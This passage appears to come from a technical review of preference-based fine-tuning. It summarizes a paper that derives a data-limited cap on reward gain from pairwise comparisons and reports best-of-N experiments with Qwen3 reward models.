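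The last row comes from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), which copied the DPO and IPO figures from an earlier report. The paper's method gives each pair its own β. It estimates whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two responses more clearly, and moves β in that direction. It scored 46.4% on the test in the table. The adjustment relies on the model's own probabilities, so it adds no evidence about how many people agree with a single label, and the target for that label is still infinite.

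Together, these results suggest that IPO's advantage, like that of χPO, is mainly protection against a badly chosen β or overly long training.

### A cap set by the data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), published in September, addresses how far a policy could go if someone used the comparisons as well as possible, which the evidence above doesn't show. In the paper's model, every possible response has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much prompts overlap in their suitable responses. The reference policy chooses among the suitable responses independently of their rewards.

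Suppose the policy may use M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Its average reward can then exceed the reference policy's by at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the first, a standard inequality says that for any positive number t,

t · gain ≤ K + log(average of e^(t(r − μ))),

where μ is the mean reward and the average is over the reference policy's responses. For normally distributed rewards, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

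The second limit comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. No policy can therefore do better than picking the best suitable response among those compared. The best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the extra 1 in the formula covers prompts that none of the compared responses suit.

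The table gives the cap when K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Every response suits every prompt (p = 1) | One in a thousand does (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 2.47σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 3.90σ |
| 100,000,000 | 6.18σ | 4.94σ |

When prompts overlap fully, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the cap on training by 21%, and the next hundredfold increase adds 15%. When prompts overlap little, the first increase raises the cap by 58%, because the smaller dataset contains only about 20 suitable responses per prompt.

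The formula also gives the largest KL budget the data can support. Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the cap. With full overlap, this point is 9.9 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million. If the policy optimizes the true rewards and these are normally distributed, the target policy has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the matching penalty is β = σ/√(2K). For σ = 1, this gives β = 0.22 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.19 for a million, so a hundred times as many comparisons justify a β only 17% smaller. At β = 0.1, the target policy would have a KL divergence of 50 nats. Real training often stops well short of its target, but the calculation suggests why runs with a small β so easily exceed the KL budget the data can support.

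The cap does not by itself imply a decline. If each response's estimated reward were its expected true reward given all the labels, a policy that maximized the estimate would also maximize the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues use this estimate to show that a policy can come close to the cap. The estimate is finite because the normal distribution of rewards acts as a prior. If a response wins its only comparison and the label is free of noise, its estimated reward rises by 0.56σ, whereas maximum likelihood would make it infinite.

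### One comparison with each of many opponents

Real labels are noisy, and in the second version of the theorem they follow the Bradley–Terry model. The upper limit stays the same. To show that noise doesn't slow the growth either, the researchers choose about √(2M) responses, compare each pair once, and score each response by its share of wins.

With 10,000 comparisons, 141 responses can each be compared once with the 140 others. Every pair still has a single label, so p̂ is always 0 or 1, but a response's share of wins can take 141 values. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the best of the 141 responses is about 2.6 above the mean and wins about 90% of its comparisons. Its 14 or so losses keep its estimated reward finite, in line with Ford's condition. By a rough calculation, its reward can be estimated from its share of wins to within about 0.3. With a million comparisons, there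 are 1,414 responses and the error falls to about 0.13.

This design covers √(2M) responses when the comparisons could have covered 2M, but this lowers the cap by a factor of only √2. The cap grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, and going from 2M responses to √(2M) halves that logarithm. The number of labels per response grows with √M, so the noise averages out as the dataset grows. Noise therefore lowers the gain at any given dataset size but doesn't change how fast the gain grows.

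The formal guarantee becomes useful only with impractically many comparisons. If the noise is as large as the spread of rewards, the proof's bound on the loss from noise drops below σ only at about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The rough calculation above is a better guide for datasets of realistic size.

### Testing the growth rate

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from the Arena 140K votes and generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs that shared no responses, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels, and its preferences were treated as the true ones. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for one pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

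The researchers tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The reward model picked the highest-scoring of N responses, and the researchers recorded the true reward at the N where it was highest. The figures therefore assume stopping at the best N, which a developer who can't measure the true reward could only approximate.

For the 0.6B models, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward. A line in √M explained 80.3%, and a line in M only 57.1%. The results were similar for the larger models and for a method that reweights responses exponentially instead of picking one. When the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, a third of them contradicted the true judge's ranking, but the line in √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation.

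This is strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first test and fit slightly better than √(log M) for the 0.6B models with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over the tested range but would separate with more data. From 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further increase equal to 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000, while log M predicts 74%.

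The experiment also differs from the theory in where its estimates come from. Each training response appeared in one comparison, so its share of wins was 0 or 1, and the graded scores had to come from parameters that the reward model shares across responses. None of the test responses had appeared in any comparison. Under the theory, the labels would provide no information about them and the gain would be zero, unless one reads the theory's "responses" as kinds of response that recur across prompts. The dataset grew by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. The researchers chose among sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with trained policies and human labels to future work.
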